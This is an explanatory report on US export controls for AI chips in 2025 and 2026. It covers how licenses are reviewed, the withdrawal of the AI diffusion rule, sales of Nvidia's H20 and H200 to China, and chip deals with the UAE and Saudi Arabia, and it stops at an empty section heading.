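# The Trump administration's deals on AI chip sales to the Gulf states and China in 2025

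## How does the United States normally decide who may buy advanced AI chips?

AI chips are processors that carry out very large numbers of calculations in parallel, which is necessary for training and running artificial intelligence models. The American company Nvidia designs most of the leading ones, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them. Because the chips have both civilian and military uses, the US government treats them as "dual-use" goods. A company that wants to send the most powerful ones to China, or to many other countries, must first get an export license, which is government permission to send a controlled item to a named buyer, often with conditions attached.

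In 2025 the administration of President Donald Trump changed who could get that permission. It dropped the AI diffusion rule, a worldwide system of limits on chip exports that the outgoing Biden administration had issued in January, and agreed to large chip sales to the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia. It stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, then allowed them again in the summer on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds. In December Trump announced that the H200, a far stronger chip, could also be sold to China, with the government receiving 25%. Much of the argument since then has been about procedure, particularly whether the departments that examine exports for security risks had their usual say.

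### Why Washington controls the chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes export rules and decides license applications, introduced broad controls on AI chips for China in October 2022. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to Implement Additional Export Controls* (2022), a summary by the law firm Thompson Hine, BIS cited China's rapid work on the largest class of supercomputers and their military uses, and said it meant to restrict China's ability to buy or make high-end chips for such purposes. *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a report by the Congressional Research Service, adds a concern about "military-civil fusion", the Chinese policy of turning commercial technology to military use. If that policy works as intended, a buyer's civilian status gives only limited assurance that the military won't use the chips.

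Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who opposes selling the H200 to China, says the controls also have a broader aim, which is to keep the American lead in AI as large as possible by denying China computing power in bulk. In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025), he argues that China already equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms and electricity, which leaves chips as the one input where the American advantage is large. According to the Congressional Research Service, others argue that selling chips to China keeps its firms reliant on American suppliers, while controls push China to develop its own chips. Which side is right depends largely on how soon China could make comparable chips in quantity regardless of US policy.

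The governing statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), can support both views. The act, which is in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, makes it national policy to restrict goods that would add significantly to another country's military potential, to the detriment of US security. But it requires the government to fully consider the effect on the American economy first, and it includes a warning that controls by one country alone work less well on goods that buyers can easily find elsewhere.

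### How regulators measure a chip

The main measure BIS uses in its chip rules is total processing performance (TPP). As *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Washington think tank IFP, explains, TPP is the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits it uses to store each number. Chips work faster but less precisely with fewer bits, so the multiplication puts different formats on one scale. The H20 performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 296 × 8 = 2,368. The H200's TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832.

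Chips also differ in memory size, which limits how much of a model fits on one chip, and in memory bandwidth, the speed at which data moves in and out of memory. Training usually depends most on processing power, while running a finished model ("inference") often depends more on bandwidth.

| Chip | Nvidia generation | TPP | Memory size | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | Hopper | about 2,400 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s |
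| H100 | Hopper | about 15,800 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s |
| H200 | Hopper | about 15,800 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s |
| B300 | Blackwell | about 60,000 | 288 GB | 8.0 TB/s |

The figures for the H20, H200 and B300 come from *AI Chart Weekly* (2025), a research note by the bank MUFG. The H100 has the same processing performance as the H200, and its memory figures come from Nvidia and are for the standard version.

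The table shows why the H20 has been hard to classify as weak or strong. It has less than a sixth of the H200's processing power but more than four fifths of its bandwidth, so it is poor for training and quite good for some inference. TPP also overstates the Blackwell generation's advantage. The B300's score of 60,000, nearly four times the H200's, assumes 4-bit arithmetic, which Hopper chips such as the H200 cannot do. At 8 bits, by IFP's figures, the version of the B300 in Nvidia's large rack systems performs about 5,000 trillion operations a second against the H200's 1,979, or about two and a half times as many. 8-bit arithmetic was still the leading format for training in late 2025.

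### The controls of 2022 and 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a license to export chips such as Nvidia's A100 and H100 to China. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which avoided the requirement by reducing the speed of the link between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed that gap by basing the requirement on TPP and "performance density", meaning processing power relative to the area of the chip. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needs a license whatever its size, while for a chip between 1,600 and 4,800 the requirement depends on its performance density. Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within these limits. The 2023 rule also extended the license requirement to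 a long list of countries that BIS groups together over national-security, missile-technology or arms-embargo concerns, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia. Sales of advanced chips to Abu Dhabi or Riyadh therefore needed a license more than a year before the diffusion rule existed, and still did after it ended.

### Rules, letters, licenses and conditions

The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) gives the president the power to control exports. The secretary of commerce exercises it on the president's behalf, in consultation with the secretaries of state, defense and energy, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does the daily work. BIS has several tools, which differ in whom they bind and how much the public sees.

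A published rule changes the Export Administration Regulations, which apply to every exporter. Most federal agencies must propose a rule and take comments before adopting it. ECRA exempts export controls from that requirement and from most other federal administrative-procedure law, including the chapter on judicial review. BIS issued the 2022 and 2023 rules as "interim final" rules, inviting comments on texts it had already adopted. ECRA still requires the president to notify a committee in each chamber of Congress before any change to the regulations and explain the reasons for it.

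BIS can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, telling it that it needs a license for a particular product or destination, even if no published rule requires one. BIS does not need to publish the letter, so outsiders often learn of it from the company. The first controls on AI chips began this way. According to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022), Nvidia and its competitor AMD received such letters in late August 2022, about six weeks before the October rule. Hogan Lovells' *BIS imposes significant new export controls on China regarding semiconductors and supercomputers* (2022) explains that the rule then turned the letters into general law. In May 2025 BIS sent letters telling makers of chip-design software that they needed licenses for China. It withdrew the requirement in July, after Beijing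 agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets to American firms.

BIS grants a license in response to one exporter's application and can revoke it without notice. The license covers only the items, uses and parties specified in it. The difficulty of getting one depends on the review policy the regulations set for the chip and the destination. BIS normally refuses applications under a presumption of denial, and judges each on its merits under case-by-case review. BIS made clear in 2023 that it could still approve an application under a presumption of denial, though the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) notes that some lawyers regard that policy as effectively a ban. For some destinations, BIS also runs a "validated end user" program, which lets approved sites receive specified goods without a separate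 license each time. It opened the program to data centers around the world in 2024.

License conditions bind the exporter, who must pass them on to the other parties. BIS writes them into the license, but the departments that review an application can propose them, so the Pentagon, for instance, can shape a sale without opposing it. When approval depends on a foreign government's promise about how it will use the goods, the secretary of state asks for that promise.

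A presidential announcement does not itself grant a license or change the export rules. Trump said in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, but the sales still needed licenses, and BIS did not change its review policy from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review until its rule of January 15, 2026.

### How an application moves through the government

An exporter applies for a license from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). *Part 750* of the bureau's regulations, which covers license processing, gives the government 90 calendar days from the date BIS registers the application to resolve the case or refer it to the president.

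In the first nine days, BIS checks that the exporter has classified the item correctly, asks for any missing information, and either acts on the application itself or refers it to the other departments. It examines the item and its intended use, the reliability of every party, and any available intelligence. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy may review any application, though each can tell BIS that it does not need to see certain kinds. Defense looks mainly at national security and regional stability, and Energy at nuclear proliferation. State considers the widest range of concerns, including national security, terrorism, crime control and sanctions.

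Each department then has 30 days from the referral to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. A department that recommends denial must give its reasons and cite the statutes and regulations that support them. The regulations treat a department that misses the deadline as having no objection. If the departments agree or do not respond, BIS issues its decision.

President Bill Clinton's Executive Order 12981, published in the Federal Register as *Administration of Export Controls* (1995), sets out successive levels of review for disagreements.

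| Level | What brings a case there | Who decides | Time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating Committee | Any disagreement among the reviewing departments | The chair, whom the commerce secretary appoints, after hearing the departments | 14 days |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | An appeal within 5 days from a Senate-confirmed official or someone acting in such a post | Assistant secretaries of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, by majority vote | 11 days |
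| Export Administration Review Board | An appeal within 5 days from the head of a department | The four secretaries, with the commerce secretary in the chair, by majority vote | 11 days |
| President | A letter within 5 days from the head of a dissenting department | The president | None given |

The Joint Chiefs of Staff and the intelligence community attend at all three committee levels but do not vote. The time limits total 90 days, with nine for BIS, 30 for the departments, 36 for the three bodies and 15 for the appeals. A case can last much longer because the clock stops for many reasons, including delays the applicant accepts, checks on the buyer abroad and requests for assurances from a foreign government. ECRA also states Congress's view that BIS should generally decide within 30 days, but this is not a binding deadline.

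Commerce starts with the advantage because its own appointee decides alone at the lowest level, the Operating Committee. On a few subjects, such as emerging technologies, ECRA lets the committee vote instead. A licensing officer at the Pentagon can recommend denial, but the objection goes no further than the committee unless a political appointee takes it up, and it reaches the president only if the secretary of defense signs the letter. If a file records no dissent, the experts may therefore have been content or run out of time, or their superiors may have chosen not to appeal.

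This appeals process applies only to license applications. When BIS writes or withdraws a rule, the secretary of commerce must consult the other departments, but they have no comparable timetable or right of appeal. The decisions to open the H200 to case-by-case review and to end the diffusion rule were both of this kind.

### The National Security Council and the president

The staff of the National Security Council (NSC), the White House body that coordinates foreign and defense policy, normally help shape policy, but they have no seat on any of these committees and cannot issue a license. They bring the departments together to work out which technologies to control and how to treat particular countries. When the departments cannot agree, the staff prepare options for the president, with the objections to each. Licensing officers then apply the resulting policy.

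The public record contains some evidence of the National Security Council's (NSC) role in coordinating export controls. The Congressional Research Service explains the aims of the chip controls by citing a speech that Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, gave in September 2022, three weeks before BIS published the rule. In January 2019, during his first term, Trump gave the commerce secretary the job of reviewing how departments settle licensing disputes. His memorandum, which appears in a note to the U.S. Code, required coordination through the process of National Security Presidential Memorandum 4, the directive that organized the NSC and its committees at the time. This coordination depends on the president, who can arrange the NSC's committees as he likes, and ECRA does not require an NSC meeting before a chip sale.

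The president has wide power over exports. ECRA gives the president the authority to control them, the commerce secretary acts on the president's behalf, and the president hears the final appeal on any license. The act requires a licensing procedure with "the participation of appropriate Federal agencies, as appropriate", which leaves a great deal to discretion. Congress endorsed the procedure in Executive Order 12981 only as its "sense", which is advisory. A president can amend the order, and under its last section no one has the right to enforce it in court. However, the government may use its ECRA powers only to further the purposes that Congress listed in the act, and it may not charge a fee for considering a license application.

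Within those limits, a president may lawfully approve a sale that the Pentagon opposes, or settle the policy before any exporter has applied. A president who overrules a department rejects its experts' advice after they have examined the sale, while one who bypasses it decides without that advice. The legal power to decide is the same in both cases, so the dispute over 2025 depends on which departments saw each proposal, how long they had to review it, and whether their objections reached the president before he decided.

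## Why was the AI diffusion rule dropped, and what took its place?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the AI diffusion rule. BIS considered the rule too complex and argued that it would hold back American companies and damage relations with friendly governments. The agency promised a simpler replacement, but the old text stayed in the regulations until November 2026. The rule that removed it contains no national caps on chip purchases.

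### Three groups of countries

BIS published the rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), on January 15, 2025, five days before Trump took office. The interim final rule had taken legal effect on January 13, but exporters did not have to comply until May 15, and approved data center operators had until January 2026 to meet certain security standards.

Until then, companies had needed a license to send advanced chips to China and many other countries. The new rule required a license for every destination, with exemptions and review policies that differed across three groups of countries. The rule identified advanced chips by total processing performance (TPP) and performance density, as the 2023 controls had, according to *The Parting Blow*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff.

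| Group | Members | Treatment of chip sales |
|---|---|---|
| Close allies | Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan, the United Kingdom | No license for buyers with headquarters in the group or in the United States |
| Middle group | All countries outside the other two groups, including India, Poland, Switzerland, the UAE and Saudi Arabia | License for larger orders, with approval likely up to a national cap |
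| Arms-embargoed countries and Macau | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, 18 other countries, and Macau | Presumption of denial |

Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* lists the members of the embargoed group. A buyer's headquarters mattered as much as its location. For a data center in Germany, a Chinese company faced the presumption of denial, while an Indian company needed a license that BIS would normally have granted.

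### The cap, and the routes to larger quantities

The AGORA archive reproduces the regulatory text as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). It gives each country in the middle group a default allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. This was a single total for the three years, and chips that had arrived before 2025 did not count. BIS would presume approval until licensed exports reached the total, and refuse applications after that. Nvidia's H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the cap converts to:

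790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 H100 chips

The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rounds the cap to 50,000 advanced GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips Nvidia sells for AI). Because the cap measured computing power, a country that bought newer chips would have reached it with fewer of them. Some 13,200 of Nvidia's B300s, at about 60,000 TPP each, would have filled it.

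The cap was one of several limits, and the others allowed a middle-group country to host much more.

| Route | Limit in TPP | H100 equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | about 1,700 |
| Default country cap, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | about 49,900 |
| Country cap after assurances to Washington | up to 1.58 billion | about 99,800 |
| "National" approved operator, per country, early 2025 | 633 million | about 40,000 |
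| "National" approved operator, per country, 2027 | 5.06 billion | about 319,900 |

Small orders needed no license and did not count toward the cap. The White House expected them to make up the overwhelming majority of orders, mainly from universities, hospitals and research organizations.

For large data centers, the rule expanded the validated end user program, which approves sites in advance. A company from any country outside the embargoed group could apply for "national" status in one country at a time. The company's allowance was separate from that country's cap and grew each quarter until 2027. A company from the United States or a close ally could apply for "universal" status, which let it build in most of the world under a single authorization. It had to keep at least 75% of its AI computing power in the United States and allied countries, and could place no more than 7% in any other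 single country. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States.

Approved operators could have no ties to the military or intelligence services of countries of concern, and had to remove advanced Chinese chips and networking equipment from their supply chains. Their data centers had to meet standards based on FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest security level for civilian cloud services, with guards or intrusion detection and no windows in the server halls. Operators also had to report twice a year on where their chips were. A national operator from the middle group also needed an arrangement between its government and Washington. A country such as the UAE could therefore have obtained far more than 50,000 chips, but only through companies that had accepted these conditions.

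### The control on model weights

The rule also introduced the first American export controls on model weights, the numbers that an AI model learns in training. Anyone who obtains them can run the model without paying to train it. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), the control applied at first to models trained with 10^26 or more computational operations. It covered only "closed" weights, which the developer keeps private. It exempted any closed model less capable than the best model with publicly available weights, so more closed models would have become exempt as open models improved.

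American and allied companies did not need a license to send controlled weights to their own secure facilities outside the embargoed countries. BIS would normally refuse applications to send them to companies from other countries. The same control covered models trained abroad on American chips, so that developers couldn't avoid it by training in another country.

### The arguments over the rule

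The Biden administration feared that advanced models would help hostile states and groups develop chemical or biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks and run mass surveillance. The rule's preamble cites 2024 assessments by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the Department of Homeland Security. The administration also wanted to influence where companies built the largest AI systems. Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, said the rule would keep the infrastructure for training frontier models in the United States and closely allied countries. Worldwide licensing would also make it harder to smuggle chips to China through third countries, because buyers there could no longer order large numbers without scrutiny.

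Nvidia opposed the rule when it came out, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). Chip designers and cloud companies then lobbied against it for months. Their main warning, according to TechRound, citing The Register, was that customers would turn to Chinese suppliers if licensing delayed American chips. In January, the White House had said that the exemption for small orders would leave most customers with fewer formalities than before, and that large operators could expand quickly once BIS had approved them.

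That is a good answer for universities and small companies. It is weaker for a government planning a large national data center, which could get more than about 50,000 H100s only through an agreement with Washington or an operator that BIS had approved. How many of these customers would have switched to Chinese chips depends on whether Chinese companies had enough good chips to sell abroad.

American partners and allies also protested the rule's impact, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Poland, a NATO member, was in the middle group, where ArentFox Schiff noted that every country got the same allocation regardless of size. India, for example, had the same default cap as Malta. A government could double its cap by aligning its export controls and technology security with Washington's, but friendly countries still had to negotiate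 for greater access, which Germany and Japan received automatically.

Other critics objected to the procedure. The National Foreign Trade Council, a business group, supported keeping AI technology from adversaries but complained that BIS seemed to have bypassed standard rulemaking. The Export Control Reform Act does not require standard rulemaking, so the complaint was more about good practice than legality. The White House said it had consulted companies, members of both parties in Congress and foreign partners over ten months. BIS also gave companies four months before they had to comply, partly so that they could comment first.

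### The announcement of May 2025

BIS acted before that period ended, and no exporter ever had to comply with the rule. Comments were due on May 15, 2025, the day compliance was to begin. BIS dated its press release May 12 and posted it on its website on May 13. Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who heads the bureau, instructed its enforcement officials not to enforce the rule.

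The bureau's public explanation was brief. Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* quotes a statement calling the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promising a much simpler one. Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* (2025) reports that the administration also said the rule would have undermined diplomatic relations. These reasons match the complaints of companies and foreign governments, but do not address the Biden administration's concern about where frontier models are trained. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* (2025) notes that BIS gave neither a timetable nor an outline for the replacement.

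Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) lists three guidance documents that BIS issued at the same time. In them, BIS explained how it interpreted its existing regulations and set no new country limits.

The guidance on Huawei's Ascend chips relied on General Prohibition 10, which forbids companies to buy, use or service a controlled item if they know that someone has broken the export rules in connection with it. BIS reasoned that Chinese companies had probably designed or made their advanced chips with American technology and without the necessary license. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Rescinds Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025) summarizes the guidance as saying that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world violates US export controls. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* summarizes it more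 cautiously, as a warning that using the chips "risks" a violation, with penalties that could include prison and the loss of export privileges. BIS published an updated press release within days. The diffusion rule's critics had feared that foreign customers would choose Huawei over Nvidia, and the warning would make that less likely if customers took it seriously.

BIS reminded companies that its "catch-all" controls can require a license because of what a customer intends to do, even when the product and destination would not. According to Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), the policy statement applied these controls to chips used for training AI models. A cloud company could therefore break the rules by renting computing power to a Chinese developer, even without shipping any chips to China, if it knew that the model would serve a prohibited purpose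 such as weapons development.

The last document advised companies on how to prevent diversion, in which chips reach users or countries that BIS has not licensed them for. Morrison Foerster concluded in *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* that BIS now expected companies to check customers more carefully, even though the licensing system had become simpler.

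### Eighteen months without a replacement

The diffusion rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations, because a press release cannot repeal a regulation. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, to examine the announcement. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a May 12 decision, found that the planned repeal was not yet final because Commerce had not taken the steps needed to complete it. But GAO held that the order not to enforce the diffusion rule was itself a rule, so Commerce had to submit the order to Congress, which could then have voted to overturn it.

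Commerce disagreed, arguing that it had only told the public how it would use its enforcement discretion at the start of a longer process. GAO replied that the order was final in practice because it applied to everyone and suspended licensing and reporting duties without any further step. According to Pillsbury, the bureau had not submitted the press release to Congress or indicated whether it would.

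The delay also created doubt about an older control. Since November 2023, companies had needed a license to supply advanced chips to any firm headquartered in China or another embargoed country, wherever the chips were going. The diffusion rule moved this requirement into the same section as its new worldwide license requirement (Holland & Knight, 2026). Exporters asked whether BIS had suspended both. BIS answered in guidance in May 2026, a year after the announcement, that the older requirement had applied throughout (Miller & Chevalier, *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update*, 2026). Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) adds that the suspension never covered sales to these firms.

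On February 26, 2026, BIS sent a first attempt at a replacement, a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation," to the White House office that reviews regulations. It withdrew the rule on March 13, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The government's regulatory agenda had described the project as a partial repeal of the diffusion rule with a "more streamlined framework" for exporting AI technology securely.

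### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded the diffusion rule on November 19, 2026, when its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) appeared in the Federal Register and took effect. This is another interim final rule, and comments are open until January 19, 2027. It calls AI "super intelligence" because an executive order changed the government's terminology.

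The new rule deals mainly with Chinese companies that use American chips over the internet. A supplier needs a license if it knows that chips will go to a data center providing a "significant" amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s, at one data center or across several linked ones. Data centers that already provide more than this have 90 days to obtain a license to continue. BIS will review applications case by case. It exempts systems that recommend products or posts to online shoppers and social media users.

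The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. American companies may still supply their own operations there without a license if the exporter reports the shipments. The commerce secretary can add countries after consulting either the secretary of state or the national security adviser. The provision does not mention the Defense Department, which usually takes part in such consultations.

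BIS kept the diffusion rule's exemption for companies that make or store chips for later export, and its provision extending American controls to foreign-made chips anywhere in the world. It removed the control on model weights and most of the other exemptions.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule's text as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. At least in this case, then, Commerce published an export rule that others in the government had written. ECRA does not name Treasury among the departments to be consulted.

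### The American AI Exports Program

The administration's other initiative promotes exports without changing the licensing rules. On July 23, 2025, Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, directing Commerce to establish the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies can propose packages that combine chips, data center equipment, models, security measures and applications for particular foreign markets. Commerce consults other departments, including State, Defense and Energy, and selects among the proposals. The chosen packages get priority access to federal help such as loans and diplomatic support.

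The packages must still comply with export controls, so a consortium that wants to build a data center in Riyadh needs a license for its chips like any other exporter. The program serves part of the diffusion rule's purpose, spreading American technology among friendly countries, but does not include caps like the rule's.

### From fixed caps to negotiation

Sales to the UAE and Saudi Arabia still needed licenses under the 2023 controls, which the November 2026 rule restored in the regulations, according to Morrison Foerster. But there was no longer a published limit on how many chips each country could have.

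Dropping the diffusion rule freed Gulf governments from a limit but also made their access to chips less predictable. Under the rule, each could expect approval for the equivalent of 49,900 H100s by 2027 and knew what it had to do to get more. Afterward, the quantity depended on what each could agree with Washington. Trump arrived in Riyadh on May 13, the day BIS posted its announcement online, and his administration negotiated the amounts for Saudi Arabia and the UAE separately.

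Negotiation let the United States set conditions for each country and ask for something in return, such as investment. But the diffusion rule had committed BIS to review the country allocations each year with the State, Defense and Energy departments. Without the rule, those departments could still object to individual license applications, but no regulation gave them a role in setting the total. An official who doubted that a country could protect several hundred thousand chips would have found it harder to raise that concern when reviewing a single shipment, after the president had already agreed to the total.

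## What did the United States agree with the UAE and Saudi Arabia?

During Trump's tour of the Gulf in May 2025, the United States signed an AI agreement with the UAE and announced a large package of commercial deals with Saudi Arabia. The governments did not publish a figure for the number of chips. The figure most often quoted, 500,000 a year for the UAE, comes from press reports about a draft. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized much smaller sales to the leading state-linked AI companies, G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) allowed G42 and other approved buyers in the UAE to import advanced chips without a license.

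### The published terms for the UAE

Trump and Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's president, unveiled plans for a campus of AI data centers in Abu Dhabi on May 15, 2025. According to the Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the campus would cover 10 square miles and have a capacity of 5 gigawatts (GW), making it the largest outside the United States. At full capacity, it would draw roughly as much electricity as five large nuclear reactors produce. The first phase is a 1 GW data center.

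G42 is building the campus. The company's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. The ruling family, the Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund Mubadala and the American private equity firm Silver Lake hold stakes in G42, according to a Reuters report in Malay Mail (2025).

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that American companies would operate the data centers and offer American-managed cloud services throughout the region. The two governments reserved the computing power for the largest American cloud companies, known as "hyperscalers", and for approved cloud providers. They expected the campus to serve customers within 2,000 miles, an area with nearly half the world's population.

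The White House described the UAE's commitments in *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025). The UAE committed to "invest in, build, or finance" American data centers at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. It also promised to bring its national security regulations closer to American ones and to protect American technology from diversion.

The Commerce Department's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, a four-paragraph summary, adds little about chips. The two governments agreed to make it easier for Emirati funds to invest in the United States and to set up a working group within 30 days to carry out the partnership. The group held its first interagency meeting ten months later, on March 26, 2026, according to an official account on UAE Preferred, a website that promotes Emirati-American business.

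### The reported 500,000 chips a year

Two days before the ceremony, Bloomberg reported that the administration was considering letting the UAE import 500,000 of the most advanced chips each year through 2027 (Hawkins, Leonard and Bartenstein, 2025, *U.S. mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips*). A fifth would go to G42 and the rest to American companies building data centers in the UAE. Two people gave Reuters the same numbers and said the arrangement might last until 2030.

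Both news agencies stressed that negotiators could still change the terms. One of Reuters' sources said that opposition inside the US government had grown over the previous day. Under the draft, a working group would later define an "advanced" chip and settle the security requirements. The draft was stricter on investment than the White House's published summary. It would have required G42 to build a similar facility in the United States for each one it built in the UAE, whereas the published commitment lets the UAE as a whole invest in, build or finance American data centers.

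The draft would have gone far beyond the diffusion rule. That rule gave the UAE a default cap of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. At about 60,000 TPP for each Nvidia B300, a year's reported quantity compares with the whole cap as follows:

500,000 × 60,000 = 30 billion TPP

30 billion ÷ 790 million ≈ 38

One year of imports would have been about 38 times the three-year cap. The ratio is this high partly because 4-bit arithmetic inflates Blackwell scores, but even 500,000 of the older H100s would have been ten times the cap.

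The comparison makes the diffusion rule look tighter than it was, because approved operators could bring in chips outside the country cap. G42's deal is better compared with the allowance for a "national" operator, which would have reached the equivalent of about 319,900 H100s in one country by 2027. Bloomberg's sources estimated that G42 could buy the equivalent of 1 million to 1.5 million H100s over the lifetime of the deal. That is three to five times the allowance, consistent with the sources' own estimate of around four times. The difference is harder to calculate for American companies, because the old rule would have limited each of them to a share of its own worldwide computing power.

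### The Saudi deals

Trump had stopped in Riyadh first, on May 13. In *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic $600 Billion Investment Commitment* (2025), the White House listed two items directly related to AI. DataVolt, a Saudi data center company, planned to spend $20 billion on American AI data centers and energy projects. Six companies, including DataVolt, Google, Oracle and AMD, were to invest $80 billion in technology in both countries. The list does not include Humain or any quantity of chips.

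The companies themselves agreed to the chip purchases. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, launched Humain that month, and Reuters reported Saudi deals for large quantities of chips from Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm. Bisnow's *Saudi Firms Pledge More Than $20B In Data Center Projects Across U.S* describes the largest deal with a published price, a $10 billion partnership between Humain and AMD to develop 500 megawatts (MW) of computing capacity. The chipmakers still needed export licenses for these sales.

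Trump and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman concluded more agreements in November 2025, which the White House presented in *President Donald J. Trump Solidifies Economic and Defense Partnership* (2025) as building on the May visit. Humain had expanded its plans by then. According to Particle.news' *U.S. Clears Nvidia AI Chip Exports to Saudi Humain and UAE’s G42*, the company planned to deploy about 600,000 Nvidia chips and had signed up Elon Musk's xAI as the first customer for a data center of roughly 500 MW. The planned number of chips was about 17 times what Commerce authorized for Humain that week.

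| Term | Standing |
|---|---|
| 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi, with a 1 GW first phase | Joint announcement by both governments |
| Emirati backing for US data centers as large as those in the UAE | Signed commitment, according to the White House |
| 500,000 chips a year for the UAE, a fifth of them for G42 | Press reports about a draft |
| $1.4 trillion from the UAE and $600 billion from Saudi Arabia | Investment pledges |
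| 500 MW of AMD systems and 600,000 Nvidia chips for Humain | Company plans |
| Up to 35,000 GB300s or the equivalent for each of G42 and Humain | US authorization, with conditions |

### Investment in return for licenses

The UAE pledged its $1.4 trillion in March 2025, when Sheikh Tahnoon visited Washington partly to ask for easier access to Nvidia chips. The money is to go into American AI infrastructure, semiconductors, energy, manufacturing and other industries over ten years. That averages $140 billion a year, about a quarter of the UAE's annual economic output of roughly $540 billion. Fortune (2025) called the sum outsized and reported that the UAE's access to chips was tied to it.

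The headline sums are better read as ambitions than as forecasts, because past investment was much smaller. According to the White House, total Emirati direct investment in the United States was $35 billion in 2023, and Saudi investment was $9.5 billion. The $600 billion Saudi package also includes purchases, among them nearly $142 billion in American weapons and military services.

The link between investment and chips became more concrete in October 2025, when news came that BIS had issued the first licenses under the May agreement. G42 and its American partners had waited about five months. The licenses covered several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for American operators in the UAE, but none for G42. TechInformed, citing Reuters and Bloomberg, reported that BIS approved the sales after the UAE had committed to a "reciprocal investment amount" in the United States. According to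 The New Arab's *US approves Nvidia AI chip exports to UAE*, a government spokesperson told Bloomberg that Commerce was "fully committed" to the partnership.

Withholding licenses let Washington turn a general pledge into specific projects, but it did nothing for security. The Emirati investments that the White House listed in May included an aluminum smelter in Oklahoma, which may create jobs but cannot make a data center in Abu Dhabi more secure.

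Fortune reported in November 2025 that Microsoft had already accumulated more than 21,000 Nvidia processors in the UAE under licenses from the Biden administration, and used them to offer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. The Trump administration increased the number of chips allowed and permitted large direct sales to Gulf companies.

### The authorizations of November 2025

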